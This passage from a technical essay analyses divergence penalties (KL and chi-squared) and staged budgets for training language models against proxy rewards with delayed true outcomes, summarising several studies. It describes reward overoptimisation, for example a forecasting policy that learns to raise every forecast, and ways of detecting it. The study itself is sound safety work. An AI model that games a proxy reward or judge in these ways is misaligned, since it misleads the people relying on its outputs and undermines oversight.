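This bound requires only that the error have finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with scores of 0 and 1, and an error with standard deviation 0.3, it guarantees a true gain of at least 40% of the proxy gain at every distance. The guaranteed gain reaches its maximum of 0.20 when all ideas score 1.

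Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a related guarantee on the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. We can derive a simple version by writing the proxy as c times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, with each reward measured in its own standard deviations. Applying the inequality to the remainder gives

true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²) ] / c

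If the correlation c is 0.6 and the χ² divergence is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least a third of a standard deviation. A proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations or less guarantees no true gain. A higher correlation allows the policy to move further from the reference policy, which agrees with Laidlaw and colleagues' result.

The penalty also changes which outputs the policy favours. If γ is the weight on χ², the exact solution is

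p(y) = p₀(y) × max(0, r(y) − k) / (2γ)

where k is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability now rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. The table applies this to the three ideas from the first section, where the judge scores them 0, 1 and 2 but their true values are 0, 1 and 0.

| | Reference model | KL penalty, β = 0.5 | Chi-squared penalty, γ = 0.25 |
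|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Idea B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Idea C | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Average judge's score | 0.50 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| Average true value | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| KL distance (nats) | 0 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The two trained policies are about equally far from the reference model in KL, but the chi-squared penalty gives more than twice the true value. No KL coefficient gives a true value above 0.38 in this example. The example favors the chi-squared penalty because the judge is wrong about the rarest idea. If the judge were right about idea C, the KL penalty would give the better result, 1.59 against 1.40.

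Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared and KL penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in training a language model from human feedback. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short total commute. The chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty and tended to be less sensitive to its coefficient. For a team with late outcomes, the lower sensitivity may matter more than the higher reward, because the team can't tune the coefficient against true outcomes.

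They also changed the penalty to compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action, where the usual penalty compares the actions the policies choose in each situation. A slightly different choice early on can lead an agent into situations the reference model never reaches. For a model that writes a single answer, a budget over the whole answer already captures much of this effect.

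Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion for models trained on a fixed set of stored preferences. They argue that KL is too weak to prevent overfitting in this setting. They propose a one-line change to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, that implicitly adds a chi-squared penalty. They prove that the changed method needs stored data covering only one good policy, not every candidate policy. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this work as primarily theoretical, and a proof about stored data doesn't directly cover a policy that generates new outputs as it trains.

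The main practical objection is that χ² grows fast. In the bell-curve model, 1 + χ² equals exp(2 × KL), so χ² is 1.7 at 0.5 nats but about 8.9 million at 8 nats. At 8 nats, the chi-squared guarantee allows the average error to rise by almost 3,000 standard deviations, while the KL guarantee allows a rise of 4s. The chi-squared guarantee is therefore useful only for small budgets or for policies that never raise any output's probability very much.

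The χ² divergence is also hard to measure from samples, because a few rare outputs dominate the average. Estimating 1 + χ² to within about 10% takes roughly 170 outputs at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and 900 million at 8 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, but that network can also be wrong.

A team whose proxy predicts raw citations should bound the reward before considering a different penalty. It can then keep the KL budget and record the largest log-ratio in each batch alongside the average. A jump in the largest log-ratio would reveal a rare exploit that barely changes the average.

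### What a wrong budget costs

On the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted, the share of the maximum gain that a KL budget achieves depends only on the ratio of the budget to the KL at which the gain peaks. If x is the square root of that ratio, the share is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| Budget as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
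|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 8 | −234% | −11% |

For best-of-n, a budget of half the peak KL keeps 91% of the peak gain and a budget of twice the peak KL keeps 83%, so small errors in either direction do little harm. A fourfold error loses a quarter of the gain if the budget is too low and all of it if the budget is too high. At eight times the peak KL, the policy is much worse than the reference model. Reinforcement learning loses a smaller share of its gain for the same error, but its peak is harder to predict.

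Uncertainty about the peak justifies only a moderately smaller budget. Suppose the true peak is equally likely to be half the predicted peak, equal to it or twice it, with the same initial slope in each case. On the best-of-n curve, a budget of 92% of the predicted peak gives the highest average gain. If the possible peaks are a quarter of the prediction, equal to it and four times it, the best budget is 73%. The reason to go lower is that the curve leaves out some harms. A bad policy may be in use for a year before its outcomes reveal the problem, and its advice may do harm during that time.

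If the budget is too small, the team learns little from the wait. On the best-of-n curve, a tenth of the peak KL keeps 53% of the gain. Since the number of outcomes needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, the team would need about three and a half times as many outcomes to detect an improvement as it would at the peak. If citations take a year to arrive, a team that starts at an eighth of the peak KL and doubles its budget after each round of outcomes will wait three years before it trains a policy at the peak.

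These figures assume that the true outcome rises at first. If the proxy is bad enough, every positive budget is too large.

### When the best budget is zero

In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to move through simulated rooms until its view exactly matched a target image. After supervised training on expert routes with written explanations, the model succeeded on 24.8% of 500 tasks. They then trained it with GRPO on single steps, giving a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0.1 for a valid but different one.

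| | Success rate | Share of stops at the wrong view |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| After GRPO, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| After GRPO, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

Both runs made the model worse, though the higher KL coefficient did less harm, so the best divergence budget tested was zero. The drop to 15.0% is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in the test tasks. Li and colleagues tried only two coefficients from this starting point, so a shorter run or an even higher coefficient might still have helped a little.

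The proxy reward did not reveal how often the model failed at whole tasks. The model trained with a β of 0.01 chose the expert's action on 72% of held-out steps but completed only 9.4% of tasks. Even if the steps were independent, a model with that accuracy would make seven correct choices in a row only 10% of the time. Li and colleagues add that training covered only situations on the expert's route, so the model never learned to recover from a mistake.

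Improving the reward helped more than strengthening the KL penalty. When Li and colleagues instead rewarded complete attempts in the simulator, the model no longer got worse. A model trained without the written explanations and with its past views kept in memory went from 50.8% to 51.4%.

Gan and colleagues' web agent is a milder case. On tasks it had largely mastered, none of the 18 runs clearly beat the supervised model, although the reward was the true outcome. On ten other tasks, the same recipe raised success from 20.0% to 42.0% in its best run. They chose those tasks because the supervised model succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. Before training, a team can check on resolved questions whether sampling ever produces better forecasts than the model's usual answer. If it never does, reinforcement learning probably won't help much.

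A team that compared only the two trained models in Li and colleagues' experiment would have picked 0.05 as the best β. Every calibration run should therefore score the untrained reference model on the same questions as the trained policies. If no trained policy beats the reference model, the team should keep the reference model and work on the judge instead.

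## Adjusting the anchor as outcomes arrive

After a team trains a policy within its first KL budget, it can collect true outcomes for that policy's outputs and use them to decide whether the next policy may move further. If outcomes take a year, the team will make only a few such decisions before it replaces the model, and each will depend on what it recorded a year earlier.

### Enlarging the budget in stages

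The cautious procedure starts close to the reference model:

1. Train a policy to a KL distance well below the predicted peak.
2. Give the policy and the reference model the same prompts. If people must act on an output before it has an outcome, choose at random which model's output they get, and don't tell them which model wrote it.
3. Wait until every output has reached the same age.
4. Subtract the reference model's average outcome from the policy's, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference.
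5. Enlarge the budget only if the lower limit of that interval is above zero. Otherwise keep the budget and collect more outcomes, or improve the judge.

The team needs new outputs from the reference model at every stage. If citations across a field rise by 20% in a year, this year's ideas will be cited more than last year's even if the policy hasn't improved, but the reference model's new ideas will get the same boost.

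Suppose the team in the running example carries out 50 ideas from each model, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the measured gain must exceed 0.39 points to pass. A policy with a true gain of 0.5 points will pass about 70% of the time.

| Month | Latest outcomes | Next KL budget if the test succeeds |
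|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 nats |
| 12 | policy at 2 nats | 4 nats |
| 24 | policy at 4 nats | 8 nats |
| 36 | policy at 8 nats | 16 nats |

The schedule allows three revisions in three years, not counting the time people need to carry out the ideas. If the true gain is 0.5 points at every stage, all three tests succeed only about a third of the time. Checking the results early doesn't solve this, because it makes false positives more likely. A team that checks the accumulating data four times has about a 6% chance of seeing a positive lower confidence limit for a useless policy at least once, compared with 2.5% for a single check.

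The rule in step 5 also has a flaw, because a policy can still beat the reference model long after it has passed the peak. On Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve for reinforcement learning, a policy at four times the KL where the gain peaks still has 61% of the maximum gain. The team could pass every test and keep doubling its budget while the outcomes got worse.

Comparing each policy with the previous one would reveal the decline, but the differences are small. On the same curve, moving from an eighth of the peak KL to a quarter raises the gain from 72% to 85% of the maximum. Detecting that increase takes roughly 30 times as many outcomes as detecting the original 72%. A team that can't collect that many outcomes should set a KL ceiling in advance, such as the predicted peak, and not exceed it just because a result is positive.

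### Testing several distances at once

The team can instead train policies at 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats in the first month and test them all together. With 50 ideas from each policy and 50 from the reference model, the team carries out 250 ideas and has the whole curve after 12 months. Testing the same four distances in sequence takes 400 ideas, because each stage needs its own reference group, and the last outcomes arrive after 48 months. At the $2,700 per idea estimated earlier, the parallel test costs about $675,000 and the sequence about $1.1 million.

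The parallel test has drawbacks. The distant policies may waste researchers' time on bad ideas, which is tolerable in a trial but not in a product with thousands of users. All four policies also depend on the same judge, so none of them benefits from what the team learns that year. Even if the policies were equally good, the top scorer would look about 0.15 points too good by chance, so the team should again fit a curve through all the results.

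Testing forecasting policies in parallel takes little extra work, because any number of them can forecast the same question. The team can deploy only the most cautious policy publicly and privately record forecasts from the others, along with the search results each one was given. When the questions resolve, it can compare the policies at every distance on the same outcomes.

### Signals that arrive before the outcome

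The *surrogate index*, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019, combines several early signals into a prediction of the long-term result. Suppose the team cares about an idea's influence over five years, so even citations after 12 months are only an early signal. It would use older papers to fit a formula that predicts five-year citations from first-year citations and field, then apply it to the new ideas. The estimated gain is the average prediction for the policy's ideas minus the average for the reference model's.

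*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The choice between the policy and the reference model must be as good as random. Early signals must predict outcomes the same way for the new ideas as for the old papers. Finally, once we know an idea's first-year citations and field, also knowing which model wrote it must not help us predict its eventual influence, a condition called *surrogacy*.

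Suppose papers have historically had six times as many citations after five years as after one. The reference model's ideas average 10 citations in the first year and the policy's average 15, so the index predicts 60 and 90 after five years. The prediction is right if the policy chose better problems. But if it learned to choose topics that researchers cite for a year and then forget, its ideas might also average 60, and the true gain would be zero. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls this kind of index, which multiplies one short-run effect by a conversion factor, an "autosurrogate".

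An early signal tends to become a less reliable surrogate for the true outcome when it is part of the reward, because training reinforces any change that raises the signal, whether or not it improves the outcome. Rewarding the policy with a judge trained on early citations creates the same problem indirectly. First-year citations can be used to check how well the judge predicts early popularity, but not whether early popularity is the right goal.

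*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) illustrates the difference between using early data to estimate long-term effects and optimising early outcomes directly. Effects estimated with a surrogate index after one month were indistinguishable from those measured on 18-month revenue. But a targeting rule optimised directly on revenue from the first one to six months didn't detectably outperform the status quo. The index's success is encouraging, though a language model has far more ways to exploit a prediction than a targeting rule does.

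A bad early signal is therefore a good reason to stop or shrink the budget. A good early signal justifies a larger budget only if the signal isn't part of the reward and the index has already correctly predicted the true gain of an earlier trained policy.

Market prices can meet the surrogacy condition for forecasts. Let p and p′ be two policies' forecasts for a question, and y its outcome. The difference between their Brier scores is

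(p − y)² − (p′ − y)² = p² − p′² − 2y(p − p′)

The outcome y appears only in the last term and isn't squared, so replacing it with its expected value leaves the average difference unchanged. If the market's price in three months is right on average, the team can use it in place of the outcome and will need fewer questions. For an event that is now at 50%, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the price in three months has a standard deviation of 0.2, the comparison needs about a sixth as many questions.

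The price must be right on average given both forecasts. If the policy's forecast reflects information that traders won't have until the end, the policy gets too little credit. It gets too much credit if people trade on its published forecasts, because their trades move the price towards those forecasts.

### Questions that resolve early

Scoring each question as soon as it resolves gives a biased sample early on, because a question that asks whether something will happen within a year can't resolve to no until the year is over. Suppose a team has 1,000 such questions, and 300 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. After three months, 75 questions have resolved, all of them to yes.

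Suppose the reference model gives every event a 30% chance, which is correct on average, and the new policy gives every event 60%.

| Months elapsed | Questions resolved | Share resolved yes | Reference model's Brier score | Policy's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 150 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so the policy appears far superior until the last day, when it turns out to be worse. The confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because the policy scores better by the same margin on every resolved question. A team that followed the staged rule after three months would enlarge the KL budget of a policy that had only learned to raise its forecasts. Training on the early resolutions would be even worse, since it would reward the policy for raising every forecast to 100%.

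The team can avoid this problem by comparing whole cohorts at a fixed age. It can wait 12 months and score all 1,000 questions together. If it wants an earlier result, it can also ask each model at the start for the chance that the event happens within three months. After three months, 75 answers are yes and 925 are no, so the team can score every question.

For research ideas, the team should count each paper's citations 12 months after publication. Counting them all on one calendar date would favor the policy whose ideas people finished first. The team should also keep abandoned projects in the cohort. Otherwise, it will judge a policy that proposes impractical ideas only on the few that worked.

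### Scoring the reasoning behind a forecast

A team could also avoid the delay by using a second model to judge whether a forecast rests on sound research. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The model searches the web in segments and summarises its evidence and current probabilities after each one. A judge that is not given the outcome scores each segment on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. The reward is the average of these scores, between 0 and 1, but serious errors such as invented facts reduce it to −1.

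Chai and colleagues prove that segment scores can remove the noise from later luck without changing the average training signal. This requires each score to equal the change in expected final reward during that segment. Their rubric scores good practice instead, and those scores are not guaranteed to match the change in expected reward.

They examined 150 forecasts for 30 live questions and found that forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal flawed reasoning. But the same result also gives little support to the idea that better reasoning scores mean better forecasts, although 30 questions are too few to be sure.

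PPO improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a live forecasting test, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 short-term Polymarket questions. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, the first gain is about three standard errors and the second is less than one. When Chai and colleagues trained the model without the summaries and gave one score to the whole search, PPO made no real difference on ForecastBench, and accuracy on Polymarket fell from 69.8% to 65.1%. The KL coefficient was 0.01 throughout, so the experiments don't show whether training on a rubric calls for a stronger or weaker anchor than training on outcomes.

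Rubric scores are most useful for detecting problems. An increase in invented evidence is a reason to stop a run, even if the forecasts turn out to be accurate. But a higher average score isn't enough to justify a larger KL budget, especially if the policy was trained on that rubric.

### Loosening the penalty or moving the reference model

If the true outcomes are good, the team can let the next policy move further from the original reference model. It can either lower β and keep that reference, or keep β and make the improved policy the new reference.

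With the same judge, moving the reference and lowering the coefficient can lead to exactly the same policy. Each round of training to the exact solution multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β), so two rounds multiply it by exp(2r/β), as would a single round with half the coefficient. With a moving reference, however, the training logs show only the distance covered in each round. In the example of three ideas, two rounds at β = 1 with a moving reference end at the policy for β = 0.5. The logged distances are 0.30 and 0.24 nats, but the final policy is 1.06 nats from the original model. The average true value rises in the first round and ends below its starting level after the second.

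In the bell-curve model, T rounds that each move the policy K nats in the same direction leave it T² × K nats from where it started. Four rounds of 2 nats add up to 32 nats, although the KL logged for each round never exceeds 2. If the rounds moved the policy in unrelated directions, the total would be 8. Chai and colleagues use the same algebra in an idealised proof about when a forecaster stops searching. Even when a KL penalty ties every update to the previous policy, repeated updates can move the policy all the way to whatever scores highest.

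Moving the reference also makes old mistakes permanent. Suppose the first judge's bias towards fashionable ideas multiplied their odds by 2.7, as in the earlier example, and the team then trains a judge without this bias. If the team returns to the original reference model, the exact solution for the new judge does not contain the old error. If the team uses the first policy as the reference instead, the factor of 2.7 carries over into every later policy.

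The argument for moving the reference is that the anchor should sit where the judge is most accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model to suit the current policy and moves the reference to that policy at the same time. The paper tests this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for the truth and setting β to 0.05. The table shows how often summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the dataset's own, with one training run for each method.

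| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a moving reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Moving reference and retrained reward model, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Moving reference and retrained reward model, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement, although the reward model hadn't changed, so the original anchor was probably too strong for this task. Ackermann and colleagues also lowered β in ordinary PPO, which helped, but less than their full method did. These results are direct evidence about the choice of anchor, but the true reward was synthetic and immediate, so they could see at once that the policy was still improving.

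A team with late outcomes should move the reference only to a policy whose true outcomes it has measured, and only when it has a new judge that is accurate near that policy. If either condition isn't met, loosening the penalty against the old reference is easier to monitor and reverse than moving the reference. A team that does move the reference should still log and cap the KL distance from the original model.

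### Retraining the judge on new outcomes

New outcomes can also improve the judge, but they come from a policy trained against the old judge. That policy produced many ideas of the kinds the old judge scored highly and few of the others. If the new judge can't be accurate on every kind of idea, training on these outcomes will make it fit the common kinds best.

The standard correction, *importance weighting*, gives more influence to examples that the current policy is more likely to write, like the reweighting of past outcomes described earlier. For a pair of outputs from the old policy, the weight is

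[ new probability of A × new probability of B ] / [ old probability of A × old probability of B ]

Ackermann and colleagues use these weights to retrain a reward model without collecting new labels. They prove a bound on its error that is proportional to the largest weight. This is a serious limitation because the largest weights become very large once the policy has moved more than a few nats.

In their language-model experiments, they therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely then counts only about 1.4% more. They got similar results at powers of 0.001 and 0.01, so the experiments give little evidence of how well the full correction would work. Even so, the complete method raised the average win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% over three random seeds. It also worked better with long stages than with short ones, which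 suits a team that can retrain only once a year.

Keeping comparable outputs from the reference model makes the correction much safer. If half the outcomes come from the reference model and half from the current policy, an output's weight is its probability under the policy divided by the average of its two probabilities. This weight can never exceed 2. In the example of three ideas at β = 1, the weight on idea C is 3.4 if all the data comes from the reference model, but only about 1.5 with mixed data.

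These weights don't correct for people's choices about which ideas to carry out. If researchers pick the most exciting half of the policy's proposals, the judge learns nothing reliable about the rest. Choosing at random avoids this. If the team must favour some ideas, it should give every idea some chance of selection, record that chance, and divide the idea's weight by it.

### Systems that learn from delayed results

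Two studies from 2026 trained models on outcomes that arrived after the models' decisions, but neither tested the anchor. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that trains forecasters on live events. Every evening, the system collects about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, and the model makes four attempts at each, searching the web and giving a probability. The system stores these attempts, looks up the outcomes the following evening, and uses the negative Brier score as the reward. The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, then tested all the daily checkpoints on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. The paper gives no KL coefficient, so the results show that delayed rewards can train a forecaster but not how far it should move from the anchor.

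The one-day delay also keeps the stored forecasts close to the model's current ones, because the model goes through only about one round of training between making a forecast and learning from it. With a 12-month delay and daily updates, it would go through about 365 rounds, and the stored forecasts might be very different from its current ones. Training in a few long stages avoids most of this mismatch.

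Missing outcomes were common even after a day. Over five days, the system couldn't retrieve answers for an average of 35.65% of the questions, partly because sources published late and some events were postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions. If they were a random sample, discarding them only wasted data. In the worst case, if every missing answer was no and half of the remaining answers were yes, the true share of yes answers would be 32%, but the model would learn to expect 50%.

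*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses a simulation to study decisions that change what happens later. A model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. Customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks, and emergency purchases use up cash needed for future stock.

Bansal and colleagues first rewarded a model for good individual decisions about restocking onions. Training raised this proxy reward, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The proxy left out spoilage, suppliers' minimum orders and the cash that all products share, and it encouraged orders so large that the warehouse refused some deliveries. The short horizon caused this overoptimisation, so more onion decisions would not have corrected it.

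They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on complete runs to the end of the quarter. Each run started from a saved morning in an earlier simulation and earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original. Their training objective clips large updates but has no KL penalty. The simulator could also replay the same future events for every run, which removed much of the luck from the comparison but isn't possible with real outcomes.

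On a business that the model hadn't seen, the trained policy lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. It also reversed its decisions to protect customers from shortages 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained policy. But the gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about $730 to a gain of about $3,700. Under the staged rule, a team with this result would keep its current budget. If the measured gain stayed the same, it would take about 27 simulated quarters per policy, instead of 12, to bring the lower end of the interval above zero.
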